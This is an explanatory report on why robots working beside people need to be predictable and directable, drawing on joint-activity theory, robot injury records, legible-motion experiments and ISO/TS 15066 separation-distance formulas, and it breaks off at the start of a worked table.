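# Predictability and directability as safety requirements for robots that work with people

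## What joint activity requires of a robot

People need a robot they work beside to be predictable and directable. A robot is predictable when the people around it can reasonably rely on its actions when planning their own. It is directable when they can change its behaviour during the work, for example by stopping it or giving it a new goal. Both ideas come from research on how people coordinate with one another and with automation. They matter for safety because more and more robots work outside the fences that used to keep people away from them.

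For example, a worker and a robot arm might clear a long table together after lunch in a factory canteen. The arm stands on the far side and stacks the metal trays in a rack at the left end, while the worker puts the glasses in a crate at the right end. Some glasses stand on trays, so the arm cannot lift those trays until the worker has removed the glasses, and she cannot safely reach for a glass while the arm is moving above it.

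Researchers call this joint activity, meaning a sustained series of actions in which what each party does depends on what the other does. If the worker and the arm had separate tables, they would be working in parallel, and the worker could ignore the arm.

### An agreement and three requirements

Robot researchers borrow an account of joint activity that began with Herbert Clark's work on language in the 1990s. Clark analysed conversation as something two people have to coordinate. They take turns, follow each other while preparing replies, and check that the other has understood. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended this analysis to relay races, road traffic and the coaching of football teams. Klein and colleagues concluded that people who act jointly need an agreement to work together, mutual predictability, common ground and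 mutual directability.

People who work together agree, usually tacitly, to make the effort to coordinate, which includes repairing misunderstandings and telling the others before dropping out. A robot arm can't make such an agreement, so the people who design and install it have to build in the behavior the agreement would require. If the gripper jams and the arm can't lift any more trays, a lamp or a tone should alert the worker so that she doesn't have to guess why the arm has stopped.

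Mutual predictability means that each party can forecast the other's actions with reasonable accuracy, including how long they will take. A worker who has learned that the arm clears the trays from left to right can collect glasses at the right-hand end without watching the arm. Klein and colleagues point out that a shared script makes inaction informative too. If the arm stops above the third tray, a glass is probably in the way. But the worker might think the arm has finished, and mistakes of that kind recur in the accident records.

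Predictions depend on common ground, the pertinent knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. The worker knows that the arm handles only trays, and the arm's software needs a matching rule that the glasses are hers to move. The parties lose common ground as the work goes on, for example when someone leaves a plate on the table and nobody has settled who moves plates, so they have to keep checking and repairing it.

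Directability covers deliberate attempts to alter what a partner is doing as conditions change. If somebody spills soup, the worker may want the arm to stay away from the middle of the table until she has wiped it. She needs a way to tell it so, and the arm has to respond in time. The arm can also direct her, for example by sounding a tone to signal that she should lift a glass off a tray.

Klein and colleagues warned that conversation is a limited model of joint activity because it doesn't cover tasks that need precise synchronisation. This gap is serious for robot arms, because a worker who misjudges a moving arm may have a few tenths of a second to correct the mistake, rather than the sentence or two that speakers have to clear up a misunderstanding.

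### Observability, predictability and directability

Klein and colleagues took the idea of directability from *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), which paired it with observability. Christoffersen and Woods were writing about automation in complex settings where failure could have grave consequences, and they objected to the habit of blaming such failures on human error. They argued that many of these systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate little. They proposed letting users see what the automation is doing and will do next, and letting them redirect it smoothly when they see a need.

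Observability in that sense covers both the present and the near future. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, separated the two and arrived at the three definitions that researchers on human-robot teams now often use:

- **Observability** means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings, available to others.
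- **Predictability** means acting so that others can reasonably rely on one's actions when they consider their own.
- **Directability** means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to be directed by them. It includes outright commands and also weaker influences, such as a suggestion or a warning.

At the canteen table, a light that shows whether the arm has power helps make it observable, a fixed left-to-right order helps make it predictable, and a button that sends it back to its rest position helps make it directable. These properties support one another, since the worker can hardly predict what the arm will do if she cannot see its state. Johnson and colleagues also include legibility in predictability, meaning the property of motion that lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently.

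Johnson and colleagues aim for enough of each property to suit the ways in which the parties depend on each other. More is not always better. An arm that displayed the angle of every joint would make it harder for the worker to find the one fact they need, which is where the arm will go next. The same holds for directability, although Johnson and colleagues make the point mainly about information. If an arm obeyed every wave of a hand, someone waving goodbye to a colleague could send it the wrong way.

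Their example of a guide dog shows why a helpful partner creates a need for control. The dog makes up for a blind person's lack of sight, but the person then has a new need to control where the dog leads. Similarly, the arm spares the worker from lifting trays but gives her the new task of holding it off when she has to lean across the table.

These definitions and the evidence behind them concern teamwork. Johnson and colleagues tried out their approach in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition in which teams operated simulated disaster robots. They also drew on an earlier field study of scientists who worked remotely with a robot in a desert. Those scientists could not watch the robot carry out commands, did not always know why it had made a decision, and could not overrule it in some situations. This is good evidence that a lack of observability and directability hampers joint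 work. But nobody in either case stood within reach of the robot, so neither case can show that these properties prevent injuries.

### Repeatability, reliability and determinism

Repeatability, reliability and determinism are older engineering terms that are easy to mistake for predictability. They describe the machine alone, while predictability also depends on what the person working with it knows, can see and has come to expect.

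Repeatability is how closely a robot returns to the same commanded position each time. If the arm sets every tray down within a tenth of a millimetre of the same spot in the rack, its repeatability is excellent, but the worker still may not know which tray it will lift next.

A robot can be reliable, meaning that it keeps functioning without failure, and still be unpredictable to the person working with it. A robot arm could run for a year without a fault while its software changed the order in which it clears items every day to save a few seconds. The worker would then have to relearn the robot's behavior each day.

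Determinism is the trickiest of the three, because it sounds like a guarantee. A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input. Say the program always sends the gripper to the nearest tray that has no glass on it. The worker, reaching for a glass, nudges a tray by two centimetres. A different tray is now nearest, and the arm swings right where it would have swung left. Someone with the program and the exact coordinates could have computed this in advance. The worker had neither, and to her the movement came out of nowhere. (The reverse can happen too. An arm that pauses for a random half-second before each lift is not deterministic, but its next move may be perfectly easy to foresee.)

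A predictable robot can still injure someone. A robot arm might swing a full rack of trays along the same arc every twenty seconds. A worker would learn the movement after a few minutes, but if she tripped and fell into the arc, the rack could still break her wrist.

### From a wrong expectation to an injury

Safety engineers would call the swinging rack a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, so a worker who knows to stay out of the arc lowers the risk without changing the hazard. A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury, such as a protective stop that halts the arm when a sensor detects a person too close. Under the international standard ISO 13849-1, engineers grade how reliably a control system carries out a safety function, from performance level a (lowest)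 to e (highest). Level d means an average of at least 10⁻⁷ but fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Near the upper limit, a stop function that ran day and night would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. The grade applies only to the stop, so an arm with a level d protective stop can still move in ways that startle people in the canteen.

Predictability affects risk because people position themselves according to what they expect a robot to do. The worker sees the arm turn back from the rack and expects it to take the next tray on the left, so she leans across the right half of the table for two glasses. The arm swings right instead, and her forearm is in its path. In this respect a confident wrong expectation is worse than none, because without one she would probably have stood back.

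The outcome then depends on directability. She may have only a bruise or no injury at all if she can stop the arm in time or a sensor triggers a protective stop, but if the only stop button is on the wall behind her, the arm will keep moving.

Neither predictability nor directability can fully replace the other. An arm moving at one metre per second covers 25 centimetres in the quarter of a second that a person typically needs to react, and it travels further while braking. At close range, a hand-operated stop will often come too late to prevent contact, though it can still limit how long the contact lasts. Predictable motion does not protect a worker when she predicts it incorrectly.

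The first robot-related death in the United States, in 1979, shows how a robot can keep working after an error. Layne (2023) recounts in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that an arm used for retrieving parts struck a worker at an automotive plant. The robot went on working, and half an hour passed before anyone found the victim. In other cases that Layne describes, a machine started unexpectedly. One worker was on top of a robot, looking for maintenance tools, when the injection moulding machine ran its automatic cycle. Another was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when the vehicle reactivated and crushed the worker.

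### What the injury records can show

Cases like these make the mechanism believable, but its frequency is harder to establish because the main US counts do not record what the victim expected.

Layne, at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the narratives in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". He found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of the narratives, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. Maintenance was mentioned in 24, often unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Someone who reaches into a robot to clear a jam presumably does not expect it to start, but Layne did not record whether the movement was unexpected. He also thinks the keyword search missed some deaths. Deaths have continued since 2017. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's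 *Accident Search Results* includes the death of a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024.

Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, reviewed the reports of severe non-fatal injuries that employers send to OSHA and identified 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. The total is small beside the 9,034 severe injury reports of all kinds that employers filed in 2024 alone, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026). But the reports cover only hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses, and only about half of US workers come under the federal scheme. Sanders and colleagues asked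 for more structured and detailed narratives, which would be needed to count how many workers were surprised by what a robot did.

The largest set of cases comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed 1,076 claims, most of them for minor injuries. Contact with objects or equipment caused 57.9 percent. Much of the rest came from overexertion and falls, where the robot's movements may have played no part. The reviewers noted whether the robot was mobile, caged and powered, and whether the application was collaborative, but they had no category for unexpected movement. The robot's power status was unclear in about a third of the claims, and in another 202 the robot was unpowered. In one case that bears directly on directability, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel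 rolled over his hand.

Ohio's yearly claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. This is possible, but changes in the robots, the workforce or the jobs could also explain some or all of the drop.

Two other analyses did look for unexpected movement, and both found a lot of it. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) coded the human and robot errors in 262 accident reports and mapped which occurred together. Unexpected activation or movement was among the robot errors with the most links to human errors. Misjudging the robot's operational status, a human error, occurred together with nine different robot errors. The most frequent pairing was inadequate lockout and a robot that had no means of detecting people and stopping for them. Lockout means cutting a machine's power and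 securing it so that nobody can switch it back on. Because this was not done properly, the robot could still move when the worker went in.

A larger study, *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025), is the only one of these sources to give an overall share. Researchers in New Zealand and Singapore used cluster analysis to group 303 accident reports into seven patterns, and over 60 percent of the accidents fell into one that they named "unexpected activation". The label describes the cluster as a whole, so the figure is looser than a finding about what each victim expected. It also cannot be taken as the share of all robot injuries, because written-up accidents are not a random sample. Guo and colleagues, for instance, took 200 of their 262 cases from an earlier study and kept only reports with enough detail to analyse.

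OSHA's category of "impact or collision" accidents, as the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor describes it, includes unpredicted movements, component malfunctions and unpredicted program changes, so a count of these accidents could not show how many happened because a robot surprised someone. Investigators in Washington State still search for robot injuries by keyword, and CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* notes that a standard classification would help them.

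In these sources, people often misjudged whether the robot would move at all. The evidence that they misjudged which way it would swing is much weaker. Most of the deaths in Layne's count appear to involve traditional industrial robots, for which he recommends guarding, complete power shutdown and lockout. For maintenance, it is largely true that predictability hardly matters for safety as long as people cut the power before they come near. This does not apply at the canteen table, where the arm is useful only while it is powered and the worker's hands are among the trays.

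## How people anticipate a robot's movements

A worker who shares a canteen table with a robot arm needs some idea of where the arm will go next before she puts her hand among the trays. If only one tray is free of glasses, she knows where the arm is going and only has to predict its route. If two trays are free, she has to work out which one the arm is reaching for from the first few centimetres of its movement.

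Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa argued in 2013 that a robot should move differently depending on whether an observer already knows its goal. They use "predictable" in a narrower sense, for motion that matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Legible motion is meant for an observer who still has to work out the goal. They compare the difference to handwriting. Careful script would be easier for a stranger to read, but people don't expect to find it in a friend's diary.

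### The mathematics of expecting and inferring

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, expressed both properties mathematically. They built on psychology research suggesting that people interpret movements as efficient ways of reaching a goal. For example, someone who sees a friend pour beans into a grinder infers that the friend is making coffee, and someone who already knows the goal expects that movement.

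To apply this to a robot, an engineer first has to write down what the observer regards as efficient. The cost function $C$ does this by giving every trajectory $\xi$ (a complete movement from start to goal) a number, which is lower the more efficient the movement looks to the observer. The predictability score is then

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi)=\exp(-C[\xi])$$

where exp(−C) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −C. The score lies between 0 and 1, and each extra unit of cost divides it by about 2.7. The most predictable trajectory is the cheapest one.

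For legibility the inference runs the other way, from the movement seen so far to the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa used Bayes' rule, by which a goal becomes more probable if the observed movement is one that a robot heading for that goal would be likely to make. Strictly, this means adding up all the ways in which the robot could complete the movement. They approximated that sum by the single cheapest completion and arrived at

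$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})=\frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\cdot P(G)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $S$ is the start, $Q$ is the robot's present position, and $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the movement between them.
- $G$ is one of the possible goals, and $P(G)$ is the probability the observer gave it beforehand.
- $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the same from the start.
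- $Z$ is a number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ via the movement so far with the cost of the best route from the start. A goal therefore becomes less probable the more the movement so far would be a detour on the way to it.

A movement is legible if the true goal becomes probable early. The legibility score averages that probability over the whole movement:

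$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int P(G^{*}\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

Here $G^{*}$ is the true goal, $\xi(t)$ is the robot's position at time $t$, and $f(t)$ is a weight that is larger earlier in the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest $f(t)=T-t$, where $T$ is the duration of the movement.

Suppose the arm's gripper starts at (0, 0) and two trays stand at A (−1, 4) and B (1, 4), with each unit equal to 20 centimetres. The arm is reaching for B. The worker thinks both trays equally likely and expects short paths, so $C$ is the length of the path. Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the gripper has 2.06 units left to B and would have 2.50 left to A. Both trays were equally far from the start, so only the difference of 0.44 matters. The odds in favour of B are exp(0.44), or about 1.55 to 1. That is a probability of 0.61, so after watching half the movement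 the worker can still do little better than guess.

If the gripper bends out to the right through (1.5, 2) before turning in to B, it is 2.06 units from B and 3.20 from A at that point. The odds in favor of B rise to about 3.1 to 1, a probability of 0.76. But the path is about 11 percent longer, which makes it less predictable to someone who already knew the goal.

| | Straight path | Path through (1.5, 2) |
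|---|---|---|
| Length, in units | 4.12 | 4.56 |
| Predictability score | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Probability of B at (0.5, 2) or (1.5, 2) | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Legibility score, at constant speed | 0.58 | 0.64 |

These numbers depend heavily on the scale of $C$. If the engineer measured the same paths in centimetres, the formula would give B a probability above 0.999 even on the straight path, and the bend would seem unnecessary. The worker's uncertainty would be the same, so the engineer has to fit the scale to how real people predict movements.

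Bending the path also helps only in some layouts. The closer together two trays are, the more the arm has to exaggerate the bend. If a third tray were to the right of B, a bend to the right would suggest the third tray, and the straight path to B would be the most legible as well as the most predictable.

### What people expected of three characters

Dragan and her colleagues tested the distinction in 2013 with videos of three "characters" reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a simulated point moving across a plane, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a person, whose head they cropped out so that gaze would not reveal the target. For each character they prepared two trajectories, one scoring higher on predictability and the other on legibility. HERB's predictable trajectory scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, and its legible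 trajectory scored 0.42 and 0.67. To isolate the effect of the hand's path, they kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both.

The researchers recruited 432 people online and divided them into groups. To measure predictability, they told people the goal, asked them to draw the path they expected, and had them rate from 1 to 7 how well the video matched their drawing. To measure legibility, they asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal.

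On average, people rated the predictable trajectories 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. This held for the point but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa report that it also held for the person, but the p-value they print is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a typo for 0.028. The legible trajectories scored 6.75 on a combined measure of speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones and 2.5 for random guessing. Both effects were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2 percent of the variation.

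The result for HERB matters most for workplaces, because real robots look more like HERB than like a moving point. To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come round from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, but thought it would do so because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time. The fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

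The mathematics needs a cost function, which is hard to choose because each of these five people had a different one, though five people are too few to show how common each expectation is. Dragan and Srinivasa call the support for their theory partial and list finding the cost function, $C$, among the open problems. A robot could learn it from movements that the user demonstrates, or the user could learn the robot's habits. Their early results on familiarisation suggest that practice helps but has severe limits, especially when the motion is unnatural. All of this concerns novices, and a worker who has cleared tables beside the same arm for a year may well expect whatever it usually does.

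### How far a robot can exaggerate

In the model, if a bend to the right makes the goal clearer, a wider bend makes it clearer still. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes a program that starts from the most predictable trajectory and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. With two goals and the paper's chosen cost function, the program never reaches a stopping point, and the path keeps swinging further out. Real observers would presumably conclude at some stage that the robot was broken.

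The researchers therefore set an upper limit, β, on the trajectory's cost and tested seven values of β, from the predictable path to a very wide detour. The videos showed a point robot and lasted 28 seconds, so that differences in people's reaction times would hardly matter. After removing inattentive participants, the researchers had 297 people. Legibility rose with β up to 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall significantly even at 320, although the researchers had expected extreme exaggeration to confuse people.

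The timing of the answers explained why. At the highest settings, people either guessed at the start or waited until the end, and few stopped the video in between. The researchers then showed another 90 people the first half of the movement and asked them to guess the target, rate their confidence and say whether the robot might be going for neither object. People were more confident at β = 40 than at 320. (The p-value printed for this comparison, 0.45, doesn't fit the test statistic beside it and looks like another misprint.) At 320 they were also much more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

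Moderate exaggeration helped people and extreme exaggeration confused them, at least for a dot on a screen. The number 40 does not apply to a factory arm, since it depends on the cost function and the scene.

A later experiment casts some doubt on exaggeration itself. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) first filmed 14 people reaching for bottles, with and without instructions to make their target clear to someone sitting opposite. When trying to communicate, people took longer (750 instead of 650 milliseconds) and many changed their grip, for example by taking the further bottle from above. Few noticeably exaggerated the path of their reach.

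Kebüde and colleagues then gave a simulated robot arm every combination of four such cues and had 30 people guess its target from 96 videos. The score was the fraction of the video that a person watched before guessing correctly, so lower was better. With no cues the score was 0.53, and exaggeration alone worsened it to 0.63. Slower motion with a changed grip lowered it to 0.46, and all four cues lowered it to 0.44.

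This doesn't refute the 2013 model, because Kebüde and colleagues copied their exaggerated path from one of the people they had filmed instead of computing it with the legibility score. They also point out that viewers saw a flat video from one angle, where a sideways bend may be hard to judge. But a worker also sees the arm from one place at a time, and a bend that is obvious from across the table may be nearly invisible from the end of the table.

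### Legible motion in shared work

Watching a video of a robot is very different from working with one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected the ingredients from bins of the matching colour, so the person could not start until they knew which cup the robot was reaching for. Each person worked with predictable motion, legible motion and functional motion, which reaches the goal and avoids collisions but is planned without regard to the observer.

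The most important order was the third, where the cups stood close together and far from the robot. The researchers measured coordination time, from the robot's first movement until the person named the right colour or reached for the right bin. Coordination time was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. It was much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. On an easier order with the cups further apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

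The time saved did not clearly shorten the task. Total time was lower with legible motion for 15 people, but the average difference was not statistically significant. In the videos, some people guessed the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. This is disappointing for output but may be good for safety, because those people were still watching the robot.

Functional motion did poorly, but an average example would probably have done better. The planner that produces it works partly at random, so the researchers generated several trajectories and picked the one with the lowest legibility score to see what happens when such a planner accidentally produces misleading motion. Their comparison therefore shows the harm that bad functional motion can do.

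People's ratings were a poor guide to what they had expected. Their scores for predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (0.91), and they tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable. Some called it "direct", although it took the longer route. When 16 other people only had to say which movement matched their expectation, with no task to coordinate, about 70 percent chose the predictable one. It seems that when a movement makes the work easier, people come to believe they had expected it all along.

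### People who walk, and people who look away

More recent work has kept the Bayesian core of the 2013 model but changed what goes into it. In the original experiments, a motionless, attentive observer guessed the robot's destination. Someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor mainly needs to know which side it will pass on, since it is obviously going to the other end.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had the observer infer which side the robot would pass on. They also added a parameter λ (lambda) for inattention, which divides the cost in the exponent, so a larger λ makes the observer less certain. At the canteen table, a λ of 2 would lower the probability of B from 0.61 to 0.55 on the straight path and from 0.76 to 0.64 on the bent one. A distracted worker would then learn slightly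 more from the bent path than an attentive one would from the straight path. As λ grows without limit, every goal becomes equally probable, however the robot moves.

In one experiment, 45 people walked up and down a hallway putting stickers on boards at each end while a mobile robot came the other way. People moved more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination, particularly if it kept updating its choice of side. They also rated the robot as more competent and the encounter as less demanding. In a second experiment, also with 45 people, legible motion (motion that makes the robot's intent clear) still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

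Goyal and colleagues also measured how early a person settled on a side to pass on and how much of the collision avoidance the robot did. These measures suit shared spaces better than people's guesses about a video because they record how people move. But smooth walking is a measure of coordination rather than safety, since a person may pass a robot smoothly at a distance that leaves no room for error.

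### Lights, gaze, projections and speech

A robot can also signal its intention without changing its path. This is useful for an arm in a tight space, where there may be no room to take a different path. EU machinery law will soon require some machines to communicate their planned actions, so the choice of signal matters in practice.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared several signals on one robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. They showed 210 people short videos in which the robot was about to turn, set off, pass someone or meet a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people predicted the robot's next action from six options. They were correct about 14 percent of the time without a signal. Body movements such as leaning or crouching raised this to 44 percent, lights to 58, spoken phrases to 82 and written ones to 88. Adding a matching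 signal to an explicit one did not raise accuracy further.

Words had an advantage partly because the robot displayed or spoke phrases such as "TURNING LEFT", and "Turn Left" was one of the possible answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may overstate how well explicit signals work, because noise, clutter, awkward viewing angles and different languages can make them harder to notice or understand in real spaces. For example, people in a canteen kitchen might not hear a spoken phrase.

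For safety, the confidence ratings are more troubling than the accuracy. People who saw no signal were right about as often as chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. Those who saw the body movements were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at 4.2. Without signals, many people were wrong about what the robot would do and still fairly confident, and a worker in that state of mind could lean across the table when it isn't safe.

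*Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which a robot's gaze led people to reach for the object sooner and made the exchange feel more natural. Speech can help two partners agree on a handover, but it can also worsen their coordination by splitting their attention between listening and looking. When people handed an object to a robot, projecting the robot's intended grasp considerably improved their experience, though a projection could do this without making the handover safer.

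Augmented-reality displays can overlay the arm's planned path, or the space it will occupy, on the worker's view. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which the robot's idle time was more than 50 percent lower and the whole job took 20 to 24 percent less time with such displays than at workstations where person and robot did not collaborate. The display may have contributed only part of that gain, since the collaboration was also new. The worker also has to wear or see the display, and a visitor who walks up to the table gets no benefit from it.

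### What the measures miss

Researchers usually test legibility by asking people to stop a video when they know the robot's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa gave correct guesses more points the earlier they came, and wrong guesses zero. Kebüde and colleagues explicitly scored a wrong guess the same as no guess. This weakness matters little for teamwork but a great deal for safety, because a wrong guess beside a real robot arm is more dangerous than no guess. A safety measure would therefore have to score the two differently.

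The 90-person follow-up of 2013 came closer, because the researchers combined confidence with correctness and counted a confident mistake against the trajectory. *ReachVox* (2025) describes another useful test, in which 18 people had to decide when a robot arm would enter a shared workspace. They saw the arm's path, a preview of its movement or the volume it would sweep through. The worker faces nearly the same question when she wonders whether she can still get her hand in and out.

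Researchers also define "legibility" differently. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) uses it for how correctly people interpret a message, such as a light pattern, and separates this from how easily they feel they understand it without instruction. The distinction is useful in workplaces because employers can train staff to read signals that are not intuitive. Because definitions vary, two studies that both report "high legibility" may have tested different things.

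### From good predictions to fewer injuries

None of these experiments measured injuries, and most could not have caused any. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) studied how a robot can signal its intentions, using a robot that moved at no more than 0.35 metres per second and always stayed at least 20 centimetres from the person. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people steered an arm with the help of its software, and the arm's speed was limited to 5 centimetres per second. The researchers also decided not to pause the arm halfway to ask people what they thought it was doing, partly because they thought stopping it might put participants at risk. These precautions are right, but because of them a wrong prediction in the laboratory causes only a moment's hesitation.

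The experiments also concentrate on robots that are already moving, but many of the recorded accidents began when a robot started unexpectedly. The 2013 formula cannot help in those cases, because before the robot moves it returns only the probabilities the observer started with. A light or tone showing that the arm still has power is more relevant to those accidents than any refinement of the arm's path.

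Better predictions plausibly help people keep their hands out of a moving arm's way, but this benefit depends on people otherwise behaving as they did before. A worker who feels sure of what the arm will do may stand closer to it or look at it less often. If she stands 25 centimetres closer to an arm moving towards her at one metre per second, she has a quarter of a second less to avoid it, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

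There is little direct evidence that people keep their distance from a robot when its motion is less predictable. In the tea experiment, some people leaned back from the arm or took a curved route around it when it moved erratically, which is consistent with this, but most carried on working comfortably next to it. Dragan and colleagues had expected people to wait until the erratic arm stopped, and suggest that being in a laboratory may have made them trust it too much. Ratings of safety and comfort were the same for predictable and legible motion, so the study provides no evidence that greater legibility made people feel safer. It did not report how close people stood to the arm.

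Trust studies offer indirect support. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues had people build pyramids with a robot and found that their trust in it rose when the task demanded more mental effort. If the same holds at work, people would rely on a robot most when they have the least attention to spare for it. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses people's attention to the robot's gripper and their distance from the robot as indicators of trust. These indicators make it easier to measure over-reliance as it develops, but they don't show that people who trust a robot more get hurt more often. People with too little confidence in a robot may freeze and wait for it to finish.

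Legible motion may also bring the arm closer to the person, even if she does nothing differently. In the worked example, the bent path runs 20 centimetres to the right of the straight one at the halfway point. If the worker is standing on the right, the arm comes nearer to her to show that it is going for tray B. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that when their program raised legibility in a scene with an obstacle, it moved the path closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect. An engineer who wants legible motion near people therefore has to set a fixed minimum distance from them, even if a closer path would be more legible.

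To allow for inattention, *PRO-MIND* (2024) proposes a safety zone that grows as a person pays less attention to the robot and shrinks when they watch it. This protects a worker who has turned to talk to a colleague. But it also lets the arm come closest when she is looking at it, so the design still relies on her interpreting its movements correctly when she has the least room for error.

A direct test of over-reliance would take longer than a laboratory visit usually allows. Researchers could have one group work with a legible arm and another with an ordinary one for several weeks, recording how close people stand and how often they look up. Then both arms, slowed and padded, would make a single movement that breaks their usual pattern. If the people beside the legible arm stood closer and were slower to pull back, they would have lost some of the safety gained from better predictions by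 working closer to the machine.

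## How robots anticipate people and keep a safe distance

Before the arm at the canteen table swings towards a tray, its software also has to allow for where the worker's hands and head could be by the time the arm could stop. Engineers can design the software to assume she will make the most dangerous movement she could, or to forecast what she will probably do.

These methods lead to very different distances. A common worst-case assumption is that a hand can move at 2 metres per second in any direction, which is 80 centimetres in 0.4 seconds. People rarely move like that. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on recorded human movements in which assuming that people would stay still was wrong by an average of 9 centimetres after 0.4 seconds. A robot arm that always leaves 80 centimetres will spend much of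 its time waiting unnecessarily, but it will hit somebody before long if it leaves only 9.

### Assuming the worst

Industry usually applies the worst-case method through speed and separation monitoring. Sensors continuously measure the distance between person and robot, and the control system slows or stops the robot while there is still room. An ordinary robot arm can't detect people nearby, so Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, use separate observer systems built into the workcell to monitor them.

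According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), factories usually surround the robot's workspace with a light curtain, and the robot stops as soon as someone crosses it. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have a laser scanner that monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot works at full speed while the warning field is empty. When someone enters the warning field, the controller lowers the speed in proportion to the remaining distance. The robot stops when they reach the protective field.

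Engineers size these fields by the protective separation distance, the shortest distance between person and robot at which the robot can still stop before contact. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets it out along with most of its terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. It equals $v_h(T_r+T_s)$, where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $T_r$ the reaction time and $T_s$ the stopping time.
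- $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, $v_rT_r$, where $v_r$ is its speed towards the person.
- $S_s$ is the robot's braking distance. If it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half of $v_r$, so the distance is $v_rT_s/2$.
- $C$ is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

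Few cells measure how fast people are moving, so engineers assume by default that a person is walking straight at the robot at a brisk 1.6 metres per second. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, report that the default rises to 2.0 metres per second when person and robot are less than half a metre apart, presumably because a reaching hand is faster than a walking body. For light-beam sensors, they give $C$ as 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the sensor's detection capability in millimetres, so an engineer using a 30-millimetre sensor has to add 128 millimetres.

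Suppose the canteen arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. The allowances for intrusion and measurement error total 0.3 metres. The second column of figures shows the same arm at a quarter of that speed, which lets it stop in 0.1 seconds.

| | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
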